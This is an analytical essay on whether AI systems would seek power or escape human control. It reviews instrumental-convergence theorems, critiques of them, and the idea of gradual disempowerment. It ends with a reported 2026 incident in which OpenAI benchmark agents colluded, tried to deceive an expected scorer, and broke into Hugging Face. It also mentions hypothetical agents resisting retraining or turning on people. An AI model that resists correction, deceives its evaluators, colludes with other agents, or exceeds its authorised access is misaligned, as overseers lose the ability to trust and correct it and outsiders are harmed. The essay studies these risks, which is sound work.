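Bostrom qualifies the list because everything on it has drawbacks. The sea squirt larva, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself and then digests part of its brain, which it no longer needs. His boldest claims are about resources. An agent whose goal was to make 32 paperclips could use any amount of extra equipment to check repeatedly that there were 32, provided the checking didn't sacrifice anything else it cared about. An agent that cared only about its home planet could still mine other planets to build defences for it. But he allows that an agent with equally powerful competitors might not find expansion worthwhile.

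All four examples increase an agent's power, in the broad sense of its ability to affect what happens, and later writers have mostly discussed power itself. Even if power is useful for most goals, it doesn't follow that humans will lose control. That conclusion needs at least five more premises:

1. Pursuit. Power must be worth getting and not just worth having. The philosopher Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that a billion dollars would help him achieve his aims, but that he is unlikely to try to become a billionaire, because he values the time it would take more than the money.
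2. Degree. The agent must want enough power to end human direction. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, observes that most people sometimes pursue money, far fewer would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone seeks total control over humanity.
3. Rivalry. The agent's power must come at people's expense. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any one of them could decide the toppings. Each has complete power over the pizza, and nobody has lost any.
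4. Training. Developers must fail to remove the tendency before they put the agent to work.
5. Success. The agent must actually get the power it seeks.

Thorstad uses the term "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit" for the claim that a wide range of agents would probably pursue something like power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. He argues that the case for AI risk needs this claim, and that the leading arguments for it establish only weaker claims.

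### Two doors

Suppose an AI has to choose between two doors. The first leads to outcome A, and the second to a choice between outcomes B and C. We don't know the AI's final goal, so we model its utilities for the outcomes (how much it wants each one) as independent draws from the same continuous distribution. Each outcome is then equally likely to be its favourite. The AI takes the first door only if A is its favourite, so it takes the second with probability 2/3. If the second door offers a choice of n outcomes, this probability is n/(n + 1), or 99 per cent when n is 99.

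Suppose A is the outcome in which the AI is switched off, and the other outcomes are things it could do if it stayed on. Almost any goal drawn in this way gives the AI a reason to stay on, even though it places no value on survival for its own sake.

The result that most goals favour staying on depends heavily on ignorance of the goal. If developers train an office assistant to stop when told, its goal is not a random draw. Suppose that 95 out of 100 such training runs produce an assistant that most prefers to shut down. The probability that it prefers to stay on is then 5 per cent, however many outcomes staying on makes possible. The result also depends on what counts as one outcome. If "stay on and write a report" is counted as a thousand outcomes, one for each possible report, instead of a single outcome, the probability that a random goal favours staying on rises from 1/2 to 99.9 per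 cent, although the machine has not changed.

The example also assumes that the AI loses nothing by pursuing the extra options. Suppose the utilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and taking the second door reduces the AI's utility by 0.2. With two outcomes behind the door, the probability that the AI takes it falls from 67 to about 47 per cent, and no number of outcomes can raise it above 80 per cent. Risk can lower the probability further. If an attempt on the second door succeeds with probability p and failure has a utility of 0, the AI makes the attempt with probability p × n/(n + 1), where n is the number of outcomes behind the door. At p = 1/2, the AI is more likely to leave the door alone than to try it, however large n is.

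Finally, the example assumes that the AI has no rivals. Suppose instead that once the AI has gone through the second door, an opponent picks whichever of B and C the AI likes less. The AI will then go through only if it prefers both B and C to A, and the probability of that is 1/3. With n outcomes behind the second door, the probability is 1/(n + 1), so adding outcomes now makes the AI less likely to choose that door.

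### The same idea as a theorem

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved results like this for longer sequences of choices. They used Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each, as specified by a reward function. A discount rate between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count compared with immediate ones, and is higher for more patient agents. An optimal policy is a way of choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible.

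They measure the power of a state by how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the state, γ is the discount rate, R(s) is the reward for being in s, V* is the most reward the agent can collect starting from s, and E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't influence the reward for the state it is already in. The fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as the agent becomes more patient.

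In the paper's main example, an agent can switch itself off for good, enter a room on the left or enter one on the right. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2, the average of one random reward. In the right-hand room, the agent can reach two states and stay in whichever it prefers, so its power there is 2/3, the average of the larger of two random rewards. In the left-hand room, it can stay in only one of the two states and can visit the other only every second turn. For a very patient agent, this gives a power of 7/12, between the other two.

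These figures depend on the probabilities people assign to different reward functions. Turner and colleagues wanted a result that doesn't depend on those probabilities, so they take any reward function and consider every way of reassigning its rewards among the states. One action does better than another for "most" reward functions if, whichever function they start with, at least as many of the reassigned versions favour the first action as favour the second.

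They then prove that keeping options open tends to be optimal. If the futures that follow one action contain a relabelled copy of the futures that follow another, and the agent can't reach either set by a different route, then the action with more futures is optimal for most reward functions at every discount rate. To prove this, they pair each reward function that favours the smaller set of futures with one that favours the larger set, which they get by swapping the rewards of matching states.

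A further theorem covers agents that maximise only their long-run average reward. If such an agent could settle in any of several states, then for any one of those states, most reward functions make it optimal to end up in a different one. Being switched off is often a single state with no exit, so most reward functions make it optimal to avoid it. In Pac-Man, for instance, most reward functions make it optimal to stay away from the ghosts, though few of them resemble the game's own scoring.

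Turner and colleagues acknowledge several limits to these results. The theorems apply to optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can observe completely, but trained systems are rarely optimal. The theorems also depend on symmetries between sets of futures, which irregular chance events can destroy. In one environment the paper describes, seeking power is a detour for most reward functions. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents would gather resources at the expense of others, and they say they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers anyone else.

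### Counting goals

Thorstad objects that avoiding shutdown is the wrong thing to prove. Shutdown avoidance would explain why people might be unable to stop an agent that was trying to take control, but not why the agent would try.

He also attacks the method of counting. He imagines replacing the single off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent does things like counting sheep. The agent can move freely around Dreamland but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough to contain copies of both rooms, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there, which suggests that developers might make an AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. A sophisticated agent would more plausibly see that the states of Dreamland are much alike and value them alike. The number of states in a region then doesn't predict whether an agent will go there, and the argument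 about shutdown depended on that number.

The objection defeats any argument that only counts states. It is weaker when the extra options differ in ways that matter for many goals. A factory can make paperclips, medicines or telescopes, and Dreamland can make none of them, so an agent that controls a factory has more options in a sense that doesn't depend on how finely anyone divides up the outcomes.

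Thorstad's last objection to the theorems is that reassigning an agent's rewards reveals little about how the actual agent will behave. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but he could not easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to his options means that many more of the possible reassignments favour crime, but it makes him no more likely to commit one. Turner and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection. They accept that designers try to specify good reward functions, which makes some functions far more likely than others, but add that it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

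Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* avoids some of the difficulty by considering only goals that people could describe compactly. This excludes the countless goals that assign value to outcomes arbitrarily and would take a very long list to write down. It calls a kind of strategy convergent if the best policies for most of the remaining goals are likely to use it. But this is still a claim about possible goals, and training might mainly produce the exceptions, whose best policies don't use the strategy.

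### Four ways of having more power

Tarsney's analysis does not use rewards or discount rates. His agent moves through a decision tree, in which each fork is either the agent's choice or a chance event, until it reaches one of a finite number of final outcomes. Each plan for moving through the tree gives every outcome a probability, and Tarsney calls this set of probabilities a lottery. The agent assigns a utility to each outcome and follows the plan with the highest expected utility, which is the probability-weighted average utility.

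Tarsney calls an agent random if people know nothing about its goals except that it prefers some outcomes to others. More exactly, its utility function comes from a probability distribution in which swapping the outcomes doesn't change the probabilities, every range of utility functions has a probability above zero, and complete indifference has a probability of zero.

Tarsney counts an agent as having more power if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries. He calls a way of ranking options weakly convergent if a random agent with two options is always at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked one, strictly convergent if the agent is always more likely to choose it, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1. These statements must hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions. He then proves how strongly convergent the ranking is under each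 of four definitions of power.

| Definition of power | Option X gives more power than option Y if | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | X offers every lottery that Y offers, and more | Strict |
| Interiority | Y's lotteries all lie strictly inside the range that X offers, so X extends that range in every direction | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | X meets the test for inclusion after someone relabels Y's outcomes | Weak |
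| Permuted interiority | X meets the test for interiority after someone relabels Y's outcomes | Strict |

Money would pass the interiority test if it made an agent more likely to succeed at anything it might try. Survival usually passes the inclusion test, because a destroyed agent has only one lottery over outcomes left, and a surviving agent could get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing.

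Permuted inclusion gives only the weak result because the extra choices may appeal only to agents that would have taken the option without them. Suppose one option gives outcomes A, B and C with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The other lets the agent choose between a lottery with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, which is the first option's lottery with A and B swapped, and one with probabilities 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The agent will prefer either of these lotteries to the first option only if it prefers B to A, which has a probability of 1/2, so the additional lottery doesn't make it more likely to take the second option.

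The four definitions leave many pairs of options unranked, and Tarsney proves that no convergent ranking can cover every pair. Suppose there are ten outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other nine equally likely. The other lets it make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the rest, with a probability of 1/4. An easily pleased agent, with a utility of 0 for one outcome and 1 for the other nine, expects a utility of 1 from the first option and 11/12 from the second. An agent that is hard to please, with a utility of 1 for one outcome and 0 for the rest, expects 1/9 from the first option and 1/4 from the second. Predicting which option a random agent is more likely to take therefore requires knowing which kind of agent is more common, which is information about agents' goals.

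### When power has a price

Gallow also assumes random desires but gets a more sceptical result. He imagines Sia, a superintelligent agent whose desires are unknown, facing a single decision. He proves that, for any two available actions, random desires are just as likely to favour one as the other. This holds for the two doors if a coin toss decides between B and C, because the second door's advantage came entirely from the AI's later choice.

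With three or more actions, Gallow finds a slight bias towards actions that leave less to chance. In his illustration, Sia has about a 38 per cent chance of choosing the most predictable of three actions, compared with 33 and 29 per cent for the other two. He also finds biases towards keeping one's desires and towards choices that allow more choices later. He denies that these amount to a bias towards survival, resources or power. For example, if Sia is a new and disruptive presence, her survival may leave more to chance than her death.

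The most important difference between Gallow and Tarsney concerns what an agent gives up by gathering resources. If Sia's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources would only delay the delivery. In Tarsney's terms, inclusion fails because the resource-gathering option doesn't offer prompt delivery. Tarsney accepts that real choices nearly always involve such trade-offs and that his two strictest definitions will therefore rarely apply exactly.

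Gallow also objects that if "power" means an ability an agent can have without giving anything up, it is trivially useful, in the same way that free birthday candles are. Tarsney replies that his results imply that an agent that would certainly prefer a wider range of lotteries will accept some small risk of a bad outcome to get it. How much risk it will accept depends on its goals.

Tarsney thinks that instrumental convergence is much more useful for predicting an agent's behavior when the agent has a good chance of gaining absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Absolute power is the best thing an agent with definite preferences could have, whatever those preferences are, and nearly absolute power is nearly as good. In a world of many powerful agents, where none can hope for anything close to absolute power and seeking it is dangerous, he expects the thesis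 to be of relatively little use in predicting what AI systems will do.

The chance of success an agent needs before it will seek power depends on how much it values what it already has. Suppose it values absolute power at 1 and a failed attempt at 0. It will then make the attempt only if its chance of success is above 90 per cent when it values its present prospects at 0.9, or above 10 per cent when it values them at 0.1. The paperclip agent that resisted retraining with a 2.2 per cent chance of success had almost nothing to lose by its own standards.

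Some defenders of the thesis argue that the drawbacks of gaining power would be small for a superintelligence. Bostrom, for instance, expects gathering resources in space to take much less effort once someone can build probes that copy themselves. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who calls the drawbacks small is making a claim about desires that are supposed to be unknown. This is right about drawbacks such as lost time or broken promises. But an agent's chance of success doesn't depend on what it wants, and greater ability would usually improve that chance.

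### What training would have to get wrong

Even if most possible goals would give an AI reason to seek power, developers don't choose its goals at random. Thorstad argues that ordinary mistakes in training would not be enough to make an AI seek control over humanity. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. To seek control, an AI would have to care far too little about the harm of disempowering people, or want something else so much that it outweighed that harm.

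Training has gone wrong in smaller ways. In one experiment Thorstad describes, developers trained an agent to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. In another, an agent rewarded for keeping the number of visibly dry tomatoes low learned to put a bucket over its head. Thorstad thinks such cases often depend on very simple systems, and that programs trained on vast amounts of human writing are much less likely to misunderstand what people want. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model he considers far from the best, to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

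This is good evidence that the model understood the objection to the plan, but weak evidence about what it would do with a laboratory, since an agent can know why people object to something and do it anyway. Its conduct with real tools would be better evidence, though Bostrom warns that good conduct might not last. An AI whose only final goal was to calculate digits of pi might cooperate with people for as long as cooperating produced more digits, and turn on them when it expected to do better without them.

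Tarsney, answering Gallow and an earlier paper by Thorstad, allows that an AI might be averse to power, but argues that someone who knew nothing about its goals would have to think an attraction to power just as likely. He also argues that the thesis doesn't need high probabilities to be worrying, because a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough. He doesn't claim that the goals of future AI systems will be anything like random, and he thinks it is unclear whether alignment will be hard.

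Thorstad and Tarsney are partly arguing about different things. Thorstad wants an argument strong enough to justify the attention governments now give to the risk, and he is right that the theorems don't provide one. But a failed argument for a conclusion doesn't show that the conclusion is unlikely. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, concedes that evidence of instrumental goals in AI systems is limited, but still recommends planning for them. A system that pursues any goal for a long time needs certain conditions, such as continued operation, so Fourie expects instrumental goals to be a normal feature that people have to manage and can't simply engineer away.

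### The goals or the options

A simple inequality separates the claims about goals from the claims about options. Suppose that an agent could gain control only at people's expense. It will try if

p × (V − h) + (1 − p) × F > S

where p is its chance of success, V is what control is worth to it, h is how much it minds disempowering people, F is the value of failing, and S is the value of remaining under human direction. Let V be 1, F be 0 and S be 0.6. An agent that doesn't mind disempowering people at all (h = 0) will try if its chance of success is above 60 per cent. If h is 0.3, it needs a chance of about 86 per cent. If h is 0.5, it won't try even if success is certain, because control is then worth only 0.5 to it.

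An AI agent's circumstances determine its chance of gaining power and what would happen to it if it failed or did not try. Training determines how much it values those outcomes and how much it minds harming people. While the chance of success is low, even an agent that does not care about human direction will usually hold back, so people can be fairly safe without knowing much about its goals. But once success is nearly certain, the agent will hold back only if training has made it care enough about human direction or content enough with its present position.

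The work of Turner and Tarsney applies to an agent whose training gave it neither of these attitudes. Such an agent would usually take near-absolute power if it were within easy reach, whatever else the agent wanted. How often training produces agents like that is an empirical question, so it can't be answered with a theorem about possible goals.

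## How human direction could end without any AI seeking power

Even if training never produced a power-seeking AI, people could still lose their say over civilisation's direction as work and decisions slowly pass to AI, a process known as gradual disempowerment. Whether this would be a loss of control depends on what we mean by control.

### What control is

In writing about AI, "loss of control" usually means that people can no longer restrain an AI system. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) instead defines control as the ability to set goals that one can plausibly attain, and then to achieve them reliably. The goals must not be certain to happen anyway, so nobody controls the sunrise. The winner of an honest lottery doesn't have control either, because she couldn't win reliably. A person, a company, a country or a loose community such as the world's mathematicians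 can have control in this sense. So can humanity as a whole, which set out to eradicate smallpox and succeeded.

Control in this sense has four parts, and AI could weaken each of them.

| Part of control | What it requires | An example of how AI could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Setting goals | Choosing goals and changing them when necessary | Recommendation systems draw social media users into extremism |
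| Control loop | Repeatedly observing, deciding and acting | People who rely on AI for years lose the skill of deciding for themselves |
| Requisite variety | Enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way | Fake evidence made with AI swamps the courts |
| Goal alignment | Lower-level goals that serve the higher-level ones | An airline's chatbot grants discounts that company policy forbids |

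In the courts case, judges lose some control but no AI gains any. Control also differs from human direction, which concerns only the goals of AI systems. Suppose every landlord in a town uses a pricing program and can change its instructions at any time. The landlords direct their programs, but if the programs respond to one another by raising rents, the town council may lose control of housing costs.

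Humanity's ability to set its own goals is the hardest part to assess. Chin and colleagues allow observers to infer a group's goals from its behaviour, because a group can have a goal that nobody gave it, as mathematicians do in pursuing mathematical truth. Inferring humanity's goals this way could hide a loss of control. If most of the world's work came to serve data centres, an observer might infer that humanity wanted data centres and was getting them. To rule out a loss of control, the observer would need separate evidence of what people wanted and whether they could still choose something else.

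People lose control when it ends without their deciding to end it, and give it up when they do decide, as a founder does when she sells her company. People who delegate a decision but can take it back do neither, just as a passenger who lets the taxi driver choose the route still chooses the destination. Some writers hold that humanity never had control. The same event can also affect people differently. If directors permanently hand their company to an AI, they give up control, the workers who used to bargain with them lose some, and the customers may never have had any.

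### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that the economy, culture and the state serve people reasonably well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These institutions also need people's labour, thought and cooperation, which limits how badly they can treat people. Kulveit and colleagues call the effect of this dependence implicit alignment, and think people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it. AI that did the work better and more cheaply would end the dependence. It would also weaken deliberate steering, because a strike achieves little if the employer doesn't need the strikers.

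In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of economic output, and workers have received about 60 per cent of output for over a century. People can buy coffee because somebody needs their work and pays them for it. If AI did the work, the wages would stop, and firms would have less reason to produce what ordinary people want. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and people moved on to others, but AI may compete with people at nearly every mental task.

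Several pressures would push firms towards AI even if their managers had doubts. A person takes years to train, while copying a trained program takes only computing power. Employers must pay social contributions and follow safety rules for human workers, but they have few such duties for software. Students may stop learning skills that they expect machines to take over, which would make the machines harder to replace. Workers might see little warning in their pay. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

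Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich, perhaps through state payments or shares, but make a shrinking proportion of economic decisions. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because automated businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

Culture has also depended on people, because ideas and customs needed human followers to spread. A custom that ruined its followers usually died out with them. AI systems that write, recommend and read could keep such ideas and customs going without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing Chat in 2023. Users shared its conversations, which became training data, and models from other companies now fall into the same manner after a few lines of prompting.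 Sydney did little harm, and it spread because people found it fascinating. It is evidence that a pattern can pass from one AI system to another, but not that it can do so without a human audience.

Governments have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials. The need for skilled workers and motivated armies gave them reason to build schools and extend political rights, and even a dictator needs police officers who will obey. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to one funded by oil, which can ignore its citizens because it doesn't depend on their taxes. This is only a tendency, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its ministries and army, and AI could remove that need as well.

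Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions can't be relied on to keep one another in check, because influence between them can do harm as easily as good. Tobacco companies, for example, used their money to sway both the law and public attitudes. Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. If the state paid everyone an income out of AI profits, people could go on shopping, but they would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. All of this could happen even if every AI system did what its owner asked, so making individual systems obedient would not prevent it.

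### Selection without intention

Competition could spread delegation to AI even if most people disliked it. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that firms which delegate their decisions to AI produce 10 per cent of a country's output and grow 10 per cent a year, while all other firms grow 5 per cent a year. After t years, the delegating firms' share of output is

0.1 × 1.1<sup>t</sup> ÷ (0.1 × 1.1<sup>t</sup> + 0.9 × 1.05<sup>t</sup>)

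The delegating firms' share of output reaches about 53 per cent after 50 years and 92 per cent after 100, even if no firm closes or changes its decision about delegating. After 50 years the other firms produce more than eleven times as much as they did at the start, so their owners might not feel that they had lost anything. This result requires a large and lasting growth advantage. If the delegating firms grew 6 per cent a year instead of 10, they would have only about 15 per cent of output after 50 years. A large share of output also doesn't give AI an equal share of control, since people may own the delegating firms and be able to replace the AI.

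The illustration is a simple case of natural selection in the general sense that Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies to AI. Following the biologist Richard Lewontin, he gives three conditions for it:

1. Variation: individuals differ in their traits.
2. Retention: later versions resemble earlier ones.
3. Differential fitness: some variants spread faster than others.

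The firms either delegate or don't, they keep to their way of working, and they grow at different rates. The Price equation, a general formula for selection, gives the yearly change. When retention is perfect, it reads

change in share = Cov(w, z) ÷ average w

Here w is a firm's growth factor, z is 1 if the firm delegates and 0 if it doesn't, and Cov is the output-weighted covariance, which measures how much growth and delegation vary together. In the first year the covariance is 0.0045 and the average growth factor is 1.055, so the share rises by about 0.43 percentage points. The equation has no term for genes, and it doesn't require any firm or program to want to spread.

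Hendrycks expects selection to favour "selfish" AI, meaning AI that behaves in ways that spread it at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. Suppose most companies tell their AI agents not to break the law, but a few tell them only not to get caught. The agents with the looser rule have more options and will tend to earn more, so other companies will copy them. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite, is selfish in this sense without having a plan. It makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat them both. A scheduling program that stored its data in a format no other program could read would likewise outlast its rivals, because its customers would find it expensive to switch. Hendrycks also predicts agents that deceive people and seek power, but human influence could shrink well before any such agents appeared.

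Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that the three conditions don't imply selfishness. Dog breeding meets all of them, yet many dogs are meek and obedient, because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich argue that the result depends on who controls reproduction. At present people decide which AI systems to build, release and withdraw, so they count these systems as domesticated. They accuse Hendrycks of starting from a minimal definition of natural selection and drawing conclusions that hold only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses. They agree with him that AI systems that "went feral", copying themselves and competing without supervision, could be a grave danger. They add that domesticated AI could be dangerous too, since an army might breed it for lethality.

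*Evolvable AI*, by the evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels, makes a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. In a statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller warns that evolving AI systems would be particularly hard to control. Boudry's response in Quillette, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), agrees that the source of selection is crucial but argues that AI is further from evolving freely than the paper suggests.

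Firms select AI somewhat as breeders select dogs, but they differ in what they can see. Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's remark that people can select only for external and visible traits. A company that compares two AI sales agents sees the revenue each brings in, but may not see which rules they broke to get it, or may not care if the harm falls on somebody else. Boudry and Friederich argue that even a ruthless market need not favour dangerous machines, and compare AI with aviation. Airlines compete fiercely, but safe aircraft spread because a crash is public and ruinous. A gradual decline in voters' or workers' influence has no such obvious moment of failure. People would still select the AI, but each would do so for a private purpose, and nobody would select the overall result.

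### Whether anyone steers technology

Roden doubts that people control technology as a whole even now. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, his book *Posthuman Life* describes technology as self-augmenting, because new techniques multiply the ways of developing others, often in distant fields. No inventor or government can foresee where this will lead. He also thinks technology has no inherent goal, and in the reviewer's reading, people may have to adjust their morals to technology rather than adjust technology to their morals.

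If Roden is right that people never controlled technology as a whole, they cannot lose that control. The social theorists Watson and Brezovec, whom Chin and colleagues discuss, go further. They hold that outsiders can disturb a political system but never command it, and they recommend watching how it works and shaping its conditions. Chin and colleagues reply that shaping conditions to get a desired result is already close to what they mean by control. Control also exists at different levels. A government that cannot direct the whole course of medicine can still ban a drug, and it can lose that ability.

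The word "control" also fits badly because implicit alignment isn't control in Chin and colleagues' sense, since nobody set it as a goal. Employers needed workers, and this happened to protect workers. Gradual disempowerment would therefore involve both a real loss of control, for instance over laws and budgets, and the end of a protection that nobody designed. People who want to keep that protection would have to build it deliberately.

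### Who could still intervene

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) complains that scenarios like these contain feedback that makes matters worse but hardly any that would slow them down. People notice what is happening to them and organise. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters have demanded rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than the textile workers were. Jedlička also doubts that all countries would follow the same path, since the European Union, China and the United States regulate AI and protect workers very differently. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door that people can decide whether to go through.

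This is a good reply to the claim that disempowerment is inevitable, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers often had only a short-lived effect, and he expects that people whose livelihoods depend on AI could form a powerful bloc to defend it. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI surveillance would let governments stop protests before they grew. Differences between countries might preserve human influence in some places, but the growth illustration applies to countries as well as firms. If a country held back and the others' advantage lasted, its people would stay in charge of a shrinking part of the world economy.

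Owners, voters and regulators would still have legal powers. Shareholders can replace a company's AI, and parliaments can require human approval for important decisions. Kulveit and colleagues propose mandatory oversight, taxes on AI revenue, limits on AI ownership of assets and AI delegates that represent individual people. They warn that costlier rules give firms more reason to evade them, and they think nobody yet has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

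A legal power can also become useless. A city council might have the right to switch off the AI that runs its water supply and food deliveries at any time. But if no one else knows how to run them, switching it off would leave the city hungry within days. The council would have lost control despite keeping its right to intervene, because it could no longer run the city without the AI. It could have prevented this by keeping trained staff and practising manual operation every year, though the expense would have looked like waste as long as nothing went wrong.

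A tool can leave people worse off without having interests, just as a river can ruin a port by changing course. This answers another objection, that tools cannot take power from anyone because they have no interests, although "AI takeover" would be a misleading name for this process. People do have one advantage, since a tool without interests will not fight back when they try to correct it. They would still have to overcome their own dependence and disagreements, and perhaps the opposition of those who profit.

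### Handing over by choice

Some people expect humans to give up control to AI rather than lose it. In the essay *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reports a conversation with a man who builds AI at a large laboratory. He told her he would prefer a different outcome to permanent rule by an AI, but he saw no alternative once superintelligence arrived, and he thought it was too late to stop that. He hoped the AI would be benevolent, and he was more afraid that everyone would die than he was of AI rule.

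Teslo found that many people there see handing control to a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes, an attitude she calls "handoverism". She quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI arrange the world as it saw fit once people were satisfied that it was fully aligned. Teslo doubts that anyone could establish that an AI was fully aligned, and asks how most of humanity would ever consent. Some people she met or read would even accept human extinction if something better followed, which raises a moral question separate from how a handover might happen.

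Teslo had lived in the city for three weeks and relied mainly on conversations and essays, so her evidence doesn't show how common the attitude is. But it does show that someone can help bring about a handover without wanting one. Jedlička's account of self-fulfilling beliefs explains how the attitude could matter. If enough depositors believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Similarly, engineers who believe nobody can stop superintelligence have little reason to try, and their work brings it closer.

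A handover of this sort is only partly a choice. The engineer goes along with it because he expects others to proceed without him, and the billions of people outside the laboratories would lose control without having chosen to. A government that let an AI run its ministries for a trial year, and could then take them back, would only be delegating. This would become a handover only when people could no longer reverse it, and they might not know when that point had passed.

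### A posthuman path with no agenda behind it

Kulveit and colleagues cite a scenario by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell in which automated companies trade more and more with one another because dealing with people is slower. Eventually they form a closed loop that needs no human workers or customers. Each program might only fill orders and pay bills. If the loop included mines, power stations and chip factories, it could keep running and expanding after people no longer had any part in it.

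Such a network could be posthuman in Roden's sense. For Roden, an agent need only maintain itself, so the network as a whole might count as one even if no program in it pursued a lasting goal. The network would come to act outside the Wide Human because people had stopped taking part in it, without any machine having to leave.

People could also remain part of a system that they don't direct. The evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg, whose work Informationsdienst Wissenschaft summarises, imagine humans and AI becoming so interdependent that humans supply energy and reproduction while AI serves as the informational hub. They call the idea speculative. The combined system would still belong to the Wide Human under Roden's definition, because each side would need the other, but people might have no say over its course.

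Neither path requires an AI with unwanted goals (step 2 of the five-step argument). Inspecting each program for hidden aims would therefore not reveal the problem, because each would be doing what somebody had asked it to do.

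## What the behaviour of AI systems in 2025 and 2026 shows

In July 2026, tests of advanced AI agents went wrong at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and at the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that examines new models. In both cases, agents acted against outsiders without being asked to. These incidents are better evidence about unwanted goals (step 2 of the five-step argument) than any toy program that collects too many keys, because the agents were general-purpose systems trained on human writing. They also provide some evidence about whether people can still correct such systems and how much the systems depend on people.

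### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, to measure how well its models could hack. In each task, an agent gets a piece of software with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string of characters, called the flag. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block such work to see what the models could do without them. On 7 July it began launching tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone.

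Two researchers from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI investigating what had happened. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate and sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 of them helped break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

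The trouble began with tasks that had no solution. ExploitGym estimates that the intended flaw is useless in 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks. OpenAI found that none of its models had solved 198 of the tasks (22 per cent), and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. The first message on the main board came from an agent that had decided its task was impossible and was asking for ideas.

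Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without using the flaw. They had also read the published paper about ExploitGym and concluded from it that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail any agent that had obtained its flag improperly. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags. Instead, they spent days trying to deceive the scorer they expected.

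The agents organised their work. One agent with an unusually large computing budget took over the notes of the agent that had started the board and sent out hundreds of assignments. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work from this coordinator, directly or through other agents. Agents named owners for shared files and let one another veto risky plans. These rules did not always work. One agent announced a plan, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, received none and went ahead.

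This work led to the break-in at Hugging Face, where the agents looked for records of other attempts at the test that might show how the scorer worked. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack started, over 90 per cent soon joined in. The agents got into private databases and code, but they had found no general way to fool the scorer by the time most of them stopped running.

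### Over-zealous work or an agenda of their own

Fortune (2026) reported in July that the AI had not known it was hacking and was only completing a task. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI's technical report similarly calls the agents' actions a by-product of their attempts to solve the tasks. But OpenAI's August statement, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), describes the same actions as misaligned with the goals of those tasks.

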